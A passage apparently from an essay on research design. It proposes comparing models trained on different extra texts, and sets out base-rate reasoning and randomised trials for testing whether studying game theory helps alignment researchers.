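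That experiment varied the question but not the training text, so it can't show which documents produced the habit. A better test would follow Tice and colleagues by training two copies of a model, one with extra text on bargaining and institutions and the other with the same amount of extra text on chemistry. Researchers could then compare how the two copies behave with users and with other agents.

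### How to measure the effect on people

Debate and assistance games both have roots in game theory, and their inventors had clearly read some. But such examples alone can't show that reading game theory makes people better at alignment. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers have studied game theory. Six of those 60 invent a useful method, and so do four of the other 40. Most of the inventors have studied game theory, but the success rate is 10 per cent in both groups. Comparing the rates requires counting the researchers who invented nothing, including the 54 who had studied game theory.

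Even a higher success rate among readers could be misleading, because people who enjoy mathematics may be more likely to read game theory and also better at alignment research for other reasons. A training programme for new alignment researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning half of its participants to a course on game theory and institutions, and the other half to an equally long course on machine learning. A year or two later, judges who didn't know who had taken which course could rate the participants' research on technical alignment.

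The trial would need about 100 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a big effect for one course, such as moving an average participant from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. If a programme had more qualified applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare those who got in with those who didn't, though this would measure the effect of the whole programme. A programme that added governance to its reading list one year could compare that year's participants with the previous year's, but AI may have changed too much in between for the comparison to be useful.
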